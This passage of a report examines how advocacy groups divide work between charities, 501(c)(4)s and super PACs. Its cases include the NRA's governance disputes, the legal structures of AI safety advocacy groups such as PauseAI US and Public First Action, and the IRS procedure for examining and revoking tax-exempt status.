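The same grant becomes doubtful if the 501(c)(4) was already paying for the project and moves its own $600,000 into elections as soon as the charity takes over the cost. The accounts might still show every charitable dollar going to education. But if an investigator found an email describing the grant as a way to free up money for a Senate race, the charity would struggle to argue that it had stayed out of the campaign.

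#### The director who works for both

The group's director earns $200,000 for 1,800 hours a year and spends 70% of her time on the charity and 30%, or 540 hours, on the 501(c)(4). The charity should pay $140,000 of her salary and the 501(c)(4) $60,000. Each should also pay its share of her benefits, office space and support staff.

This is safe if her time records support the split, but doubtful if the boards agreed on 70/30 years ago and nobody has checked since, because she may divide her time differently in an election year. If she spends 720 hours on the 501(c)(4)'s work, it should pay 40%, or $80,000. If it paid only the usual $60,000, the charity would be covering $20,000 of her work for the 501(c)(4), possibly including meetings about which candidates to endorse.

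The 501(c)(4) should pay the charity the difference every month, so that the charity does not lend it staff time during a campaign. The director cannot endorse a candidate at the charity's events or in its newsletter, even during hours that the 501(c)(4) pays for. Candidates and reporters will know her as the head of both organisations, so she should state which one she is speaking for.

#### Is 40% on elections too much?

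The 501(c)(4) spends $1.2 million of its $3 million, or 40%, on elections. That is below half, but no rule fixes the limit, so it is doubtful whether that share is safe. The law firm Steptoe says court decisions and executive actions were also changing the rules ahead of the 2026 election.

In 2013 the IRS offered some organisations with delayed applications quick approval if they kept campaign work below 40% of both their spending and their time, including volunteers' time. The threshold applied only to those applicants. An organisation at exactly 40% would not have qualified, and one with hundreds of volunteers canvassing for candidates might have been well over the limit.

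The IRS could also bring the organisation's campaign spending up to $1.5 million, half of its budget, by reclassifying $300,000 of its other spending as campaign work. Advertisements in October that praise a senator's record on AI would be an obvious target, even if the organisation had recorded them as lobbying.

The charity's grant lowers the percentage of the 501(c)(4)'s spending that goes to elections. If the charity stopped paying for the $600,000 project and the project ended, the 501(c)(4) would spend $2.4 million in total, and its $1.2 million on elections would be exactly half. A decision by the charity's board could therefore put the 501(c)(4)'s tax status at risk. Before each election year, the 501(c)(4) should calculate what the percentage would be without the grant.

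A safer plan would be to spend $600,000 on elections and move the other $600,000 to lobbying. Elections would then be 20% of the budget with the grant and 25% without it. Donors who want more election spending and don't mind appearing in a super PAC's public reports could give to one directly.

A 501(c)(4) that spends on elections may also owe tax. Under section 527(f), it owes 21% of whichever is smaller, its net investment income or its campaign spending. If this one earned $40,000 on its reserves, it would owe about $8,400. If it had no investments, it would owe almost nothing.

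### The New York verdict on the NRA's leaders

Separate accounts do not help much if the people running them hide what they spend. In February 2024 a New York jury found that Wayne LaPierre, who had led the NRA since 1991, had violated his duties and cost the NRA $5.4 million. He had repaid about $1 million and owed the rest. The jury ordered Wilson Phillips, a former treasurer, to pay $2 million. It also found that the NRA had mishandled charitable funds and violated the state's whistleblower law, according to ABA Journal's *NRA general counsel violated statutory duties but caused no monetary harm*.

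The Trace (2024), a news organisation that covers gun violence, describes how the spending escaped notice. Executives charged private jets, hotels and meals to credit cards from the NRA's public relations firm, Ackerman McQueen, which sent the NRA vague invoices. An accountant hired by the state estimated that this cost $4.3 million from 2015 to 2019. From 2012 to 2021 the NRA also paid another vendor $45 million more than its contracts authorised. LaPierre approved those payments and had taken trips on the vendor's yacht.

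Internal warnings did not always work. Craig Spray, the NRA's new treasurer, declined to sign its annual IRS return in November 2020 because he was unsure where some figures had come from. LaPierre fired him early the next year, two days after Spray criticised the decision to file for bankruptcy. Most of the board had not known about the decision in advance, and a judge later dismissed the case.

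The verdict concerned waste and private benefit rather than charitable money reaching candidates, but vague invoices that hide a hotel bill could also hide an illegal subsidy. If a charity and its 501(c)(4) hire the same consultant, each should have its own contract and receive itemised invoices, and someone who does not report to the director should check the invoices.

LaPierre's lawyer argued that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, had set out to destroy a political enemy. The New York Appellate Division rejected the claim of retaliation in June 2026 in *People v National Rifle Assn. of Am., Inc* (2026). The judges noted that reports of misconduct had appeared before the investigation began, and that the investigation had found ample evidence. They upheld the repayment order and a ten-year ban on LaPierre serving as an officer or director of the NRA. LaPierre did not dispute the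 jury's findings in that appeal. An official's hostility may explain why an investigation starts, but it is a poor defence if the investigation finds bad accounts.

The scandal also weakened the NRA's electoral arm. The Trace reports that the group has spent far less on politics since 2019 and that its membership and revenue have fallen sharply.

### When the two boards fall out

On 5 January 2026 the NRA sued its own foundation. Reformers who had campaigned against LaPierre's management had won a majority on the NRA's board in 2025, while the Foundation's trustees were mostly former NRA directors from the faction that had lost.

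Under the Foundation's original bylaws, the NRA's board elected most of the trustees, and a majority of them had to be NRA directors. The NRA alleges that the trustees tried, mostly at a meeting in August 2025, to change this so that they would elect their own successors. They then hired an executive director, asked for the NRA's donor lists and approved no funding for its programmes in 2026. The NRA says about $160 million is at stake.

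The Foundation says that it is upholding its fiduciary duties and that the claims have no merit, according to Bearing Arms (2026), a pro-gun news site. The Foundation has an arguable point, because the District had accused the trustees of giving the NRA whatever it wanted, and the settlement expressly allowed them to reject the NRA's grant requests.

Knox (2026), in *NRA Foundation Rebrands as 1791 Foundation Amid Fight Over $200 Million Treasury*, blames the settlement for letting the trustees break away with the money. Knox isn't a neutral observer, because his brother was one of the reform candidates for the NRA's board. The settlement left the Foundation free to amend its bylaws if it followed its existing rules and the law, but did not order the trustees to choose their own successors. The NRA argues that the Foundation did not meet those conditions.

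The courts have not settled the main dispute. In June 2026 the Foundation renamed itself the 1791 Foundation. Later that month a federal judge let the NRA's trademark claims continue but dismissed its claims under District law because they raised new questions that a local court should decide (Petrolino 2026, *NRA and Foundation Feud Levels Up*). The NRA refiled those claims in the District's courts, and the Foundation countersued in Virginia (Petrolino 2026, *National Rifle Association Files Suit in D.C. Superior Court Against Foundation*).

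In an earlier dispute of this kind, the NAACP sued its former Legal Defense Fund in 1982 to stop it from using the NAACP's initials. The NAACP lost on appeal in 1985 because it had waited too long to object.

A group can reduce the risk when it creates the second organisation. In *Practitioner Perspectives on Using 501c4 Organizations for Charitable Lobbying*, Fei and Gorovitz (2019) describe choosing directors as a balance between common purpose and separation. One reasonable compromise is for the founding organisation to appoint most of the second organisation's board, and for the charter to prevent any change to this arrangement without the founding organisation's consent. A few independent directors should decide on any grant, loan or fee between the two. A written licence should state who owns the name and when the second organisation must stop using it.

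Gifts need clear terms as well. The Foundation's 2024 annual report recorded about $36 million as designated for the NRA, less than a quarter of the $160 million in dispute. The NRA says that figure is incomplete, but its claim to much of the rest depends on what donors heard at fundraising events and what they probably intended. An AI safety charity that raises money for a particular programme should name the programme in the gift agreement and say who will run it if the charity and its affiliate separate.

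## Which of these structures AI safety groups have copied

Most of the American groups that campaign for AI safety laws started in 2020 or later, so their founders could choose among structures that other movements had taken decades to develop. By the end of 2026 these groups had set up charities, 501(c)(4)s and super PACs, but none of the main ones had built a large paying membership.

| Group | Charity | 501(c)(4) | Election work | Local groups |
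|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Since 2022 | Action Fund, since July 2023 | None announced | None announced |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Center for Responsible Innovation | Since late 2023 | Allowed in the 501(c)(4); no PAC announced | None announced |
| Encode | Unclear | Unclear | $10,000 to a Utah candidate in 2026 | Began in 2020 as a student network |
| PauseAI US | Yes, with the 501(h) election | Action Fund, still being set up in late 2024 | None announced | More than 50 |
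| Humans in Control | Since 2026 | Since 2026 | Through the 501(c)(4) | Forming since 2026 |
| Public First Action | None announced | Since late 2025 | Three super PACs | None announced |
| Center for AI Policy | None announced | 2023 to 2025 | Endorsed two candidates | Student groups at 25 colleges |

### Adding the second arm early

Dan Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, in 2022. It added a lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, in July 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's page on the fund. Intellispect, a database of nonprofit tax filings, lists the fund as a 501(c)(4) with two employees at the end of 2023. The fund took in $718,870 that year, according to Cause IQ, a similar database.

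The Sierra Club had also prepared early, but it set up a second charity and kept lobbying through the first. The Center for AI Safety created a new organisation, the Action Fund, to lobby, so the Fund's lobbying should not endanger the deductibility of gifts to the Center. The Center also had a stronger reason to act early, because section 504 now bars a charity that loses its status through excessive lobbying from becoming a 501(c)(4) organisation, as the club did. If the Center gave the Action Fund start-up money in 2023, that gift is now well outside the 24 months that the transfer rules ordinarily cover.

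Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) seems to have begun as a 501(c)(4), the status given in its *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded it in late 2023. Its sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation, probably came later, since the charity's website describes deductibility as subject to IRS approval.

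According to the Center for Responsible Innovation's *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy*, ARI lobbies and does political work, while the center, a charity, does policy research and educates policymakers. They may share resources under a formal legal agreement, and gifts to each pay only for its own activities. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights and its foundation divide their work in much the same way.

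Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026, describes itself as a combined charity and 501(c)(4). It wants to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 presidential election. According to Humans in Control (2026), the charity pays for public education, volunteer training and local chapters, and the 501(c)(4) pays for candidate work that a charity cannot legally fund. The group therefore separates the two mainly by election work rather than by lobbying. That can work if the charity keeps its lobbying within the legal limits, but the staff need to know exactly when a volunteer's question to a presidential candidate becomes campaign work.

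Older movements took much longer to set up a separate charity. The NAACP worked for 31 years before it had one, and Brady for nine. Gabrielle Giffords's group added its charity in 2016, after three years, so the AI safety groups continued a trend toward adding one sooner.

### Campaigning as a charity

PauseAI US lobbies and organises protests for an international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced AI. Its founder, Holly Elmore, first worked as an individual organiser, funded by gifts of about $400 to $10,000 from people who did not need a tax deduction. She then began to set up both a charity with the 501(h) election and a 501(c)(4), the PauseAI US Action Fund, and found that the process could take more than a year and a half.

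In the meantime Manifund, an existing charity, acted as fiscal sponsor so PauseAI US could seek foundation grants. PauseAI US stopped using Manifund when it obtained its own charitable status.

In its appeal for funds, PauseAI US (2024) budgeted $260,000 a year for salaries, about $24,000 for operating costs and up to $15,000 for events. If all $299,000 counted as exempt purpose expenditures, the 501(h) election would let the group spend up to $59,800 a year on lobbying, including at most $14,950 on grassroots lobbying. One full-time lobbyist could use up most of the $59,800.

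Several rules let the group do more advocacy than these figures suggest. PauseAI US depends heavily on volunteers, whose time does not count toward the 501(h) limits. A protest that demands a pause without referring to any bill is not lobbying. Calling for the treaty probably isn't lobbying yet either, because under the Treasury's regulation a treaty counts as legislation only once the President's representative begins to negotiate it.

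In 2024 PauseAI US held workshops where members of the public wrote to California legislators about SB 1047, a state AI safety bill. The staff time spent on these workshops would ordinarily count as grassroots lobbying. The group has since grown. On its donation page, it now reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails from supporters. It will probably need the Action Fund if it wants to pay for advertisements about a bill.

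PauseAI US is the AI safety group most like the Sierra Club of 1966, because it is a charity that asks the public to write to legislators. Unlike the club then, it has fixed spending limits to rely on.

Encode is harder to classify because it does not give its legal type on the page where it lists its staff, victories and funders. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15, and it has helped pass AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

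Its spending offers a clue. In January 2026 Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, as the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) reports. Days later Fiefia introduced an AI safety bill that Encode supported. Charities may not give to candidates, so if the gift was lawful, it came from an organisation that is not a charity. (The federal ban on gifts from a corporation's funds covers federal candidates, and states set their own rules.)

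But Encode also lists several foundations among its funders, including the Heising-Simons Foundation, and foundations mostly give to charities. Encode may have both a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4) arm, or it may be a 501(c)(4) that accepts restricted foundation grants. It could clear this up by publishing the name and tax status of the organisation that pays for its political gifts. Otherwise, an opponent could base an IRS complaint on the newspaper article alone.

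### The Center for AI Policy, a 501(c)(4) on its own

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. It asked Congress for strong AI safety laws, including compulsory audits of the most advanced models and a government office that could block dangerous ones. With an average of about six full-time staff, it had held 406 meetings in Congress and drafted a model bill by spring 2025.

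Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, then announced that the usual donors had declined to renew its funding and that it would close within 30 days unless others funded it. It closed later that year.

The legal form of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) made its fundraising harder. CAIP told donors that its 501(c)(4) status gave it more influence on policy but meant that they could not deduct their gifts. A sister charity could have paid for much of CAIP's work, which included 14 research papers, 122 blog posts and 20 events, some of them expert panels on subjects such as AI and education. The charity could have raised deductible gifts and accepted foundation grants without the paperwork of expenditure responsibility.

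The lack of a charity does not by itself explain the closure, because ARI was also a 501(c)(4) and did much better. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $3 million over two years for ARI's general support. ARI's revenue rose from $502,000 in 2023 to $5.2 million in 2024, according to Lucido Data's *AMERICANS FOR RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION LTD*.

CAIP hired too quickly, some staff did not suit their jobs, and much of the founding team left early. It also spoke more bluntly about catastrophe than most groups in Washington, and some funders feared that advocacy could make AI safety a partisan issue. Green-Lowe argued that the movement was spending far too much on research and too little on advocacy. He was asking for money at the time, but CAIP's closure does show how few funders a 501(c)(4) of this kind could turn to in 2025.

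A charity would have let CAIP seek money from more donors, but it would also have needed its own board and accounts. That would have been a heavy burden for a group whose director wrote all the grant applications himself until October 2024.

### Public First Action and its super PACs

AI safety groups did little in elections before late 2025. Then Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, set up Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) tied to three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC works with both parties. Defending Our Values registered on 25 November 2025, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks political spending by technology companies.

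Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by 30 June 2026. The AI company Anthropic gave the group $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic restricted both gifts to public education and policy work, so Public First Action cannot use them to influence any candidate's election (Anthropic, 2026).

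Other donors therefore had to pay for the election work. According to a calculation in Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs by their early 2026 filings. It gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC alone in the next quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

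Together these transfers come to about $15.5 million, or 19% of the $80 million, which is well below half. But the tax test depends on what an organisation does with its money and time, and Public First Action may not have spent everything it had raised. If it had spent only $40 million by then, the transfers would have been 39% of its spending.

Some of its other work could also count as campaigning. Early in 2026 the group was planning television advertisements to thank Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, for her work on technology policy, and others for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who was up for re-election (Matthew Urwin, *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*). The group could present these as policy advertisements, but the IRS might count praise for a candidate in an election year as campaigning.

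Anthropic's restricted gifts indirectly allow Public First Action to spend more on elections. If the group spends the whole $40 million on education, it could spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections and still keep elections just under half of its total spending, which may be the most the law allows.

Super PACs also suit the group's supporters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Public First PAC $1 million, 200 times what a traditional PAC could accept from one donor in a year.

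In their largest effort, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. Leading the Future, a rival network that favours light regulation, spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Unlike the NRA, which could ask its members in a district to vote for a candidate, Public First had to reach almost every voter through advertising. One primary is not enough to show whether having members would have changed the result.

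Carson's roles at ARI and Public First Action also show why separate organisations matter. ARI, where he is president, refuses money from for-profit corporations, while Public First Action accepts money from Anthropic. Both groups can follow their policies honestly if they keep their accounts separate.

### Members and local groups

None of the seven groups funds itself mainly through membership dues, as the Sierra Club and the NRA long did. Some have volunteers and local groups, which can give them influence with legislators without bringing in much money.

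PauseAI US has copied these structures most fully, with more than 50 local groups in 25 states. It trains volunteers to run events, collect petitions and meet their representatives. CAIP tried something similar on a smaller scale. In February 2025 it brought teams from 14 universities to Congress to demonstrate the risks of AI, and it later expanded the network to 25 colleges. It also planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that autumn, but the plan depended on funding it did not have.

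Encode moved in the opposite direction. It started as a network of unpaid students, but Revanur told Qureshi (2026) that she found it hard to turn their energy into results. Encode now builds coalitions of people who already have a stake in AI policy, including actors, conservative family groups and parents whose children died after using AI companions. A coalition lets a small staff draw on other organisations' supporters. But those supporters may leave when a bill no longer concerns them, and Encode does not collect their dues.

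Humans in Control is trying to build a base of its own. Its paid staff train volunteers, who then recruit and lead their own teams. The group is concentrating on states that vote early in the presidential primaries. It also asks for small recurring donations, which are the closest thing to dues in any of the seven groups. It admits it is too early to know whether volunteers will stay and build teams that can work without close supervision.

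### Large donors instead of dues

The available figures show how much AI safety groups depend on a few donors:

- Anthropic's $40 million was at most about 40% of what Public First Action had raised by late July 2026, counting the $80 million raised by June and the second $20 million gift.
- Open Philanthropy's $3 million would be 53% of ARI's combined revenue for 2023 and 2024, if all of it arrived in those years.
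- One donor gave $90,000 of the roughly $100,000 that PauseAI US raised in its 2024 appeal, according to its fundraising page on Manifund.

Going by the first figure, most of Public First Action's money had by then come from donors other than Anthropic, although Citation Needed describes the Public First network as funded chiefly by Anthropic. Many of those donors are anonymous, so some could be Anthropic employees, who have given to the super PACs. In April 2026 Anthropic was still Public First Action's only disclosed donor, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

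The Sierra Club's dues were $9 a year in 1966, or roughly $90 at today's prices. At that rate, a group would need about 222,000 members to match one of Anthropic's $20 million gifts with a year's dues. The club had 131,000 members at the end of 1971, after its fastest growth.

AI safety groups are funded differently from older movements, but the difference is easy to overstate. The Sierra Club and the NRA relied on dues, but Everytown has relied far more on wealthy donors, and the American Cancer Society's advocacy arm has relied far more on its sister charity. Advocacy groups that started or expanded in the past 25 years often look more like the AI safety groups than like the Sierra Club of the 1960s.

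Relying on large donors carries different risks for different groups. The Future of Life Institute gave PauseAI US $200,000 in 2026 to raise public awareness and build community engagement (*PauseAI US*, 2026). If PauseAI US lost its charitable status, such grants would become much harder to get, and it has no large dues-paying membership to replace them. Donations to Public First Action are not deductible, so it does not face that risk. It raised $20 million in ten days in June 2026, which its organisers attributed to anger at the other side's spending. But it depends on a few very large donors, who could stop giving just as suddenly.

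Some groups have tried to limit their dependence on the AI industry. Encode refuses money from corporations and from executives at the top AI companies. Humans in Control accepts gifts from those companies' employees, but not from their founders or most senior executives. Both groups still have to find other donors to replace the money they turn away.

### Copying or convergence?

A competent nonprofit lawyer would recommend a charity with a sister 501(c)(4) to almost any group that wants both deductible gifts and unlimited lobbying, so two movements can have identical structures without either having studied the other. A founder's statement that they modeled their group on another would be better evidence of copying, as would a shared feature that the law does not require.

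None of the seven groups says it modeled its legal structure on the Sierra Club, the NAACP or the NRA. When they explain their structures, they give legal reasons. The Center for Responsible Innovation cites the limits on charities, and Elmore wanted access to foundation grants. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley (not the Sierra Club's historian), gave $500,000 directly to the Public First super PACs. He told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) to keep some donors' names private "seems pretty standard".

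The evidence for copying is stronger for organising methods than for legal forms. Jon Warnow, who took over Humans in Control in August 2026, co-founded the climate group 350.org and helped to organise the People's Climate March. Humans in Control calls its system of volunteer teams a "snowflake" model, which Barack Obama's 2008 campaign made well known. Felix De Simone, who lobbies for PauseAI US, worked on state campaigns for clean energy in Massachusetts and for protecting pollinators in California. These organisers brought methods from environmental and electoral campaigns, but there is no sign that they chose the legal forms. Both groups had already decided on a charity and a 501(c)(4), and Warnow arrived after Gates had founded Humans in Control.

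The best-documented case of copying is by the AI industry. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Fortune (2025) put its planned spending at $100 million. It copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to punish candidates who favoured strict regulation and reward allies in both parties.

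Revanur points out that Josh Vlasto, who runs Leading the Future, had advised Fairshake, and that OpenAI's Chris Lehane had helped set it up. She opposes Leading the Future, but Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) also found that the AI industry's donors, among whom it counted Anthropic, were closely following the cryptocurrency industry's approach.

Public First probably also took some of its design from Fairshake. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Public First launched months after Leading the Future to counter it. Both networks have one committee for Republicans and another for Democrats, as Fairshake did. Neither tax law nor election law requires that split, so it is better evidence of imitation than the 501(c)(4) is. But a bipartisan group could adopt the split without copying anyone, since few Republican donors want to pay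 for advertisements that help Democrats.

Other industry groups also use 501(c)(4)s. Leading the Future funds one called Build American AI. Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, set up another, Innovation Council Action, to promote President Trump's AI policies. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reports that people expected it to add a super PAC, but that it started slowly. Because groups that want opposite laws use the same types of organisation, shared tax and election rules explain the choice better than a shared tradition does.

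The two main networks move money in opposite directions. Leading the Future is a super PAC that gives money to a 501(c)(4), so its own donors appear in public reports. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) that gives money to super PACs, so its donors can stay out of those reports.

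## Preparing for and answering an IRS challenge

The Sierra Club's donors learned that their deductions were in doubt before the IRS had examined anything. Today the IRS normally has to finish an examination, allow an appeal and issue a final letter before a charity loses its status, and it must keep the examination confidential. This process is much fairer to charities than the 1966 procedure, but it can take years, and it protects small donors far better than the large donors most AI safety charities depend on.

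### From a complaint to an examination

Besides complaints from the public, the IRS finds cases through computer analysis of annual returns, referrals from other agencies and news reports, according to ICNL's *IRS Investigations of Nonprofits* (2026). Complaining has recently become easier. The IRS opened an online form for tips around February 2026, and it generally pays whistleblowers 15 to 30% of the money it collects through their information, according to Protect Democracy's *What if … your organization is concerned about an IRS investigation?* (2026). (Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, is suing the Treasury and the IRS over their treatment of nonprofits.)

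The IRS's mildest response is a compliance check, in which it asks about a charity's filings without inspecting its books. The charity can refuse without penalty, but the IRS may open a full examination if the check raises concerns.

An examination usually begins with a letter and a list of requested documents, which may include financial statements, board minutes and donor records. A charity with a sister 501(c)(4) should also expect to produce the agreement on shared costs, staff time logs and the paperwork for every grant between the two. Protect Democracy warns that shared staff and transfers between sister organisations can themselves prompt an examination. The IRS can also interview staff, visit the office and use a summons to get records from the charity's bank.

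Before any letter arrives, the group should find a tax lawyer who understands its structure and choose one person to handle all contact with the IRS. Once the charity has a representative, its staff usually don't have to attend meetings with the examiner unless the IRS issues them a summons.

Staff should leave the files as they are, because altering or destroying records during an investigation can be a crime. So can making a false statement to an agent, even when not under oath.

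An examiner who suspects fraud can refer the case to IRS criminal investigators, who may visit without warning. According to ICNL, the IRS manual tells civil examiners not to reveal a parallel criminal investigation. The lawyer should therefore treat every answer in a civil examination as possible evidence in a criminal case.

No rule sets how long an examination may last, but the IRS generally has three years from the filing of a return to assess tax, and longer if the return was fraudulent or left out something substantial. The examination of Greenpeace USA took about six months but began two years after the complaint.

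Many examinations leave the charity's status unchanged. The IRS may find nothing wrong, or close the case after the charity corrects a problem. Less often, the two sides sign a closing agreement, in which the charity promises specific changes or pays an agreed sum. A charity can also ask for an official from the IRS's appeals office to mediate a faster settlement, but only before the IRS proposes to revoke its status.

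### A proposed revocation and the appeal

If the examiner concludes that the charity no longer qualifies, the IRS sends a proposed revocation that explains the facts, law and reasoning behind it. The charity generally has 30 days to file a written protest, which is very little time to answer a legal argument about several years of work, especially without time logs.

The division that examined the charity reads the protest first. It can change its position or send the case to the Independent Office of Appeals, which holds a conference with the charity and can settle after weighing the risk that the IRS would lose in court. A charity that skips this appeal loses its access to court, because a judge will hear the case only after the charity has used every remedy inside the IRS.

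The charity keeps its status while the IRS investigates, and its donors can still deduct their gifts. The IRS is not allowed to tell donors about the investigation, but the charity is, and it should probably tell its largest funders before a newspaper does.

### The final letter and the court

A charity normally loses its status on the date of the final letter. The IRS can sometimes backdate a revocation, for example if the charity misstated important facts in its application. Even then, donors who gave before the public notice can usually keep their deductions.

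A charity that loses its 501(c)(3) status can continue as a taxable organisation, but section 504 stops it from becoming a 501(c)(4) if it lost that status over lobbying or campaign intervention. The IRS can't close the charity, but it may pass its findings to a state attorney general, who has wider powers.

If a charity that spends most of what it raises loses its exemption, the tax bill may matter less than the lost gifts. The New York Post calculated that the Southern Poverty Law Center, a large civil rights group, would have owed roughly $354,000 in federal income tax for 2024 without its exemption (Franey, 2026, *Trump admin set to target George Soros nonprofit, Southern Poverty Law Center*).

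Under section 7428 of the tax code, the charity has 90 days from the final letter to ask a court to declare that it still qualifies. It can choose the Tax Court, the Court of Federal Claims or the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The section gives the Washington court its own subpoena power (Holland & Knight, 2025), which could help a charity that wants evidence from officials. An applicant can also sue if the IRS has not ruled on its status within 270 days. Charities have rarely used section 7428 to fight a revocation.

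The section does not help a charity that automatically loses its status for failing to file its annual return three years in a row. This failure is the most common reason for revocation and the easiest to avoid.

While the case is in court, donors have only limited protection. According to the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2007), an individual can safely deduct up to $1,000 in total for gifts made between the published notice of revocation and the first court decision against the charity. A married couple counts as one donor, and anyone responsible for the conduct that led to the revocation gets no protection. If the charity wins, its donors can deduct their gifts as usual.

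Suppose a donor who saves 35 cents on each deducted dollar gives $100,000 during the lawsuit. The donor saves $35,000 if the charity wins but only $350 if it loses, because only the first $1,000 would then be deductible. A charity that raises $2.4 million a year from 12 donors of $200,000 each could promise a deduction regardless of the outcome on only $12,000 of it, or 0.5%. A group that raised the same sum from 24,000 members paying $100 each could promise it on the full amount.

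| Stage | What the charity provides | Can donors deduct new gifts? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance check | Answers about its filings (voluntary) | Yes | No fixed limit |
| Examination | Books, minutes, agreements, time logs, interviews | Yes | No fixed limit; about six months for Greenpeace USA |
| Proposed revocation | Written protest | Yes | 30 days to file |
| Appeal | Evidence and legal argument | Yes | No fixed limit |
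| Final letter | Decision on whether to sue | Not safely, once the IRS publishes its notice | 90 days to sue |
| Court | Proof that it still qualifies | Up to $1,000 for each individual or couple, or in full if the charity wins | No fixed limit |

A charity with a few large donors should keep a reserve to cover its legal costs and several months of salaries. Foundations don't need a deduction, but if the charity lost its status, they would have to use the more awkward procedure for grants to non-charities. Revocation would hurt a 501(c)(4) less because its donors have no deduction to lose. Such groups have also been able to use section 7428 since 2015.

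### How the procedure differs from 1966

Under today's procedure, donors could ordinarily have deducted gifts they made to the Sierra Club in the six months between the IRS's warning and its ruling, even though the club eventually lost.

A charity in 1966 also had no direct way to ask a court to restore its status. It could only pay a small tax and sue for a refund, or seek an injunction. In 1974 the Supreme Court made injunctions very hard to get, which in effect let the IRS remove a charity's status "in its absolute discretion", according to *Contesting Adverse IRS Determinations Through Declaratory Judgment Actions*. Congress responded with section 7428 in 1976.

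A charity still generally cannot sue to stop an examination or challenge the rules in advance. Religious broadcasters challenged the ban on campaign intervention, but a federal court in Texas held that the law against suits to restrain tax collection barred their case, Parker Tax Pro Library reports.

The government still has one power that works much as the IRS's letter to the Sierra Club did in 1966. If the executive branch designates a charity as a supporter of terrorism, section 501(p) suspends the charity's tax exemption immediately, without an IRS examination. The charity can challenge the designation in court, but it cannot contest the suspension through the tax system. The government has used this power against only a few groups.

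### Section 7217 and its limits

In 1966 the Sierra Club suspected that a congressman had prompted the IRS's letter through the Treasury. Congress later made some political requests of this kind a crime. *26 USC 7217* bars the President, the Vice President, their staffs and cabinet members other than the attorney general from asking the IRS, "directly or indirectly", to start or stop an audit or investigation of a particular taxpayer. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. A violation can bring up to five years in prison.

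The section leaves several gaps:

- It doesn't apply to members of Congress. The call that the Sierra Club suspected would have been lawful for the congressman even under today's law, though the Treasury Secretary could not have passed it on to the IRS as a request to investigate.
- It doesn't cover the attorney general, who can refer suspected tax crimes to the IRS and decides whether to prosecute violations of section 7217.
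- It protects a "particular taxpayer". A President can tell the IRS to concentrate on a type of activity without naming a group, even if everyone can guess which groups he means.
- It allows some written requests from the Treasury Secretary that follow from a change in tax policy.

The exception for the attorney general became important in May 2026, when Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, drew up an arrangement requiring the IRS to drop any audits of President Trump, his family and their affiliates, according to Political Wire's *Audit Immunity for Trump Family Puts IRS in a Bind* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. The previous week, Public Citizen (2026) had argued that a settlement preventing the IRS from examining the President's returns would violate section 7217, which forbids a President to request, even indirectly, that the IRS end an audit. The exception may protect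 an attorney general who acts alone, but it does not cover a President who asks for an audit to be dropped.

The section also assumes that the Treasury Secretary and the head of the IRS are different people. In October 2025 Scott Bessent held both jobs, one of them in an acting capacity, according to a letter from House Ways and Means Committee Democrats.

A charity that suspects a political motive can raise it in its defence, but it must meet a high standard. If the IRS asks a court to enforce a summons, the charity can question officials about their reasons only if it points to specific facts that suggest bad faith. To prove selective enforcement, it must show that the IRS generally leaves similar groups alone and singled it out for an improper reason, such as its speech. Because tax examinations are confidential, a charity will rarely know how the IRS has treated similar groups.

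### Three earlier episodes

From 1969 the IRS had a unit called the Special Service Staff, which investigated political activists. Its list held about 8,000 people and 3,000 organisations, according to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976). Most of the listed groups that the committee's chairman named were liberal or politically neutral, such as the NAACP, the American Civil Liberties Union and the American Library Association, but he also named the Conservative Book Club. Donald Alexander abolished the unit soon after he became commissioner in 1973. He told the committee that "inappropriate" was the kindest description of the unit's work.

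The clearest judicial finding of political interference came in the case of a charity applicant of the same period, the Center on Corporate Responsibility. The Center, which pressed companies to behave better on pollution and discrimination, applied for charitable status in September 1970. The IRS objected to its campaigns for shareholders' votes, so the Center handed those campaigns to a sister organisation. By February 1973 the IRS's reviewing lawyers had unanimously approved a favourable ruling.

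The file then went to a deputy chief counsel who was a political appointee. An employee who had not worked on the case before wrote an 80-page draft refusal at home in her own time. The Center sued on 2 May 1973, and the IRS refused its application two weeks later. The Center's lawyers found a handwritten note in the file that read "perhaps White House pressure".

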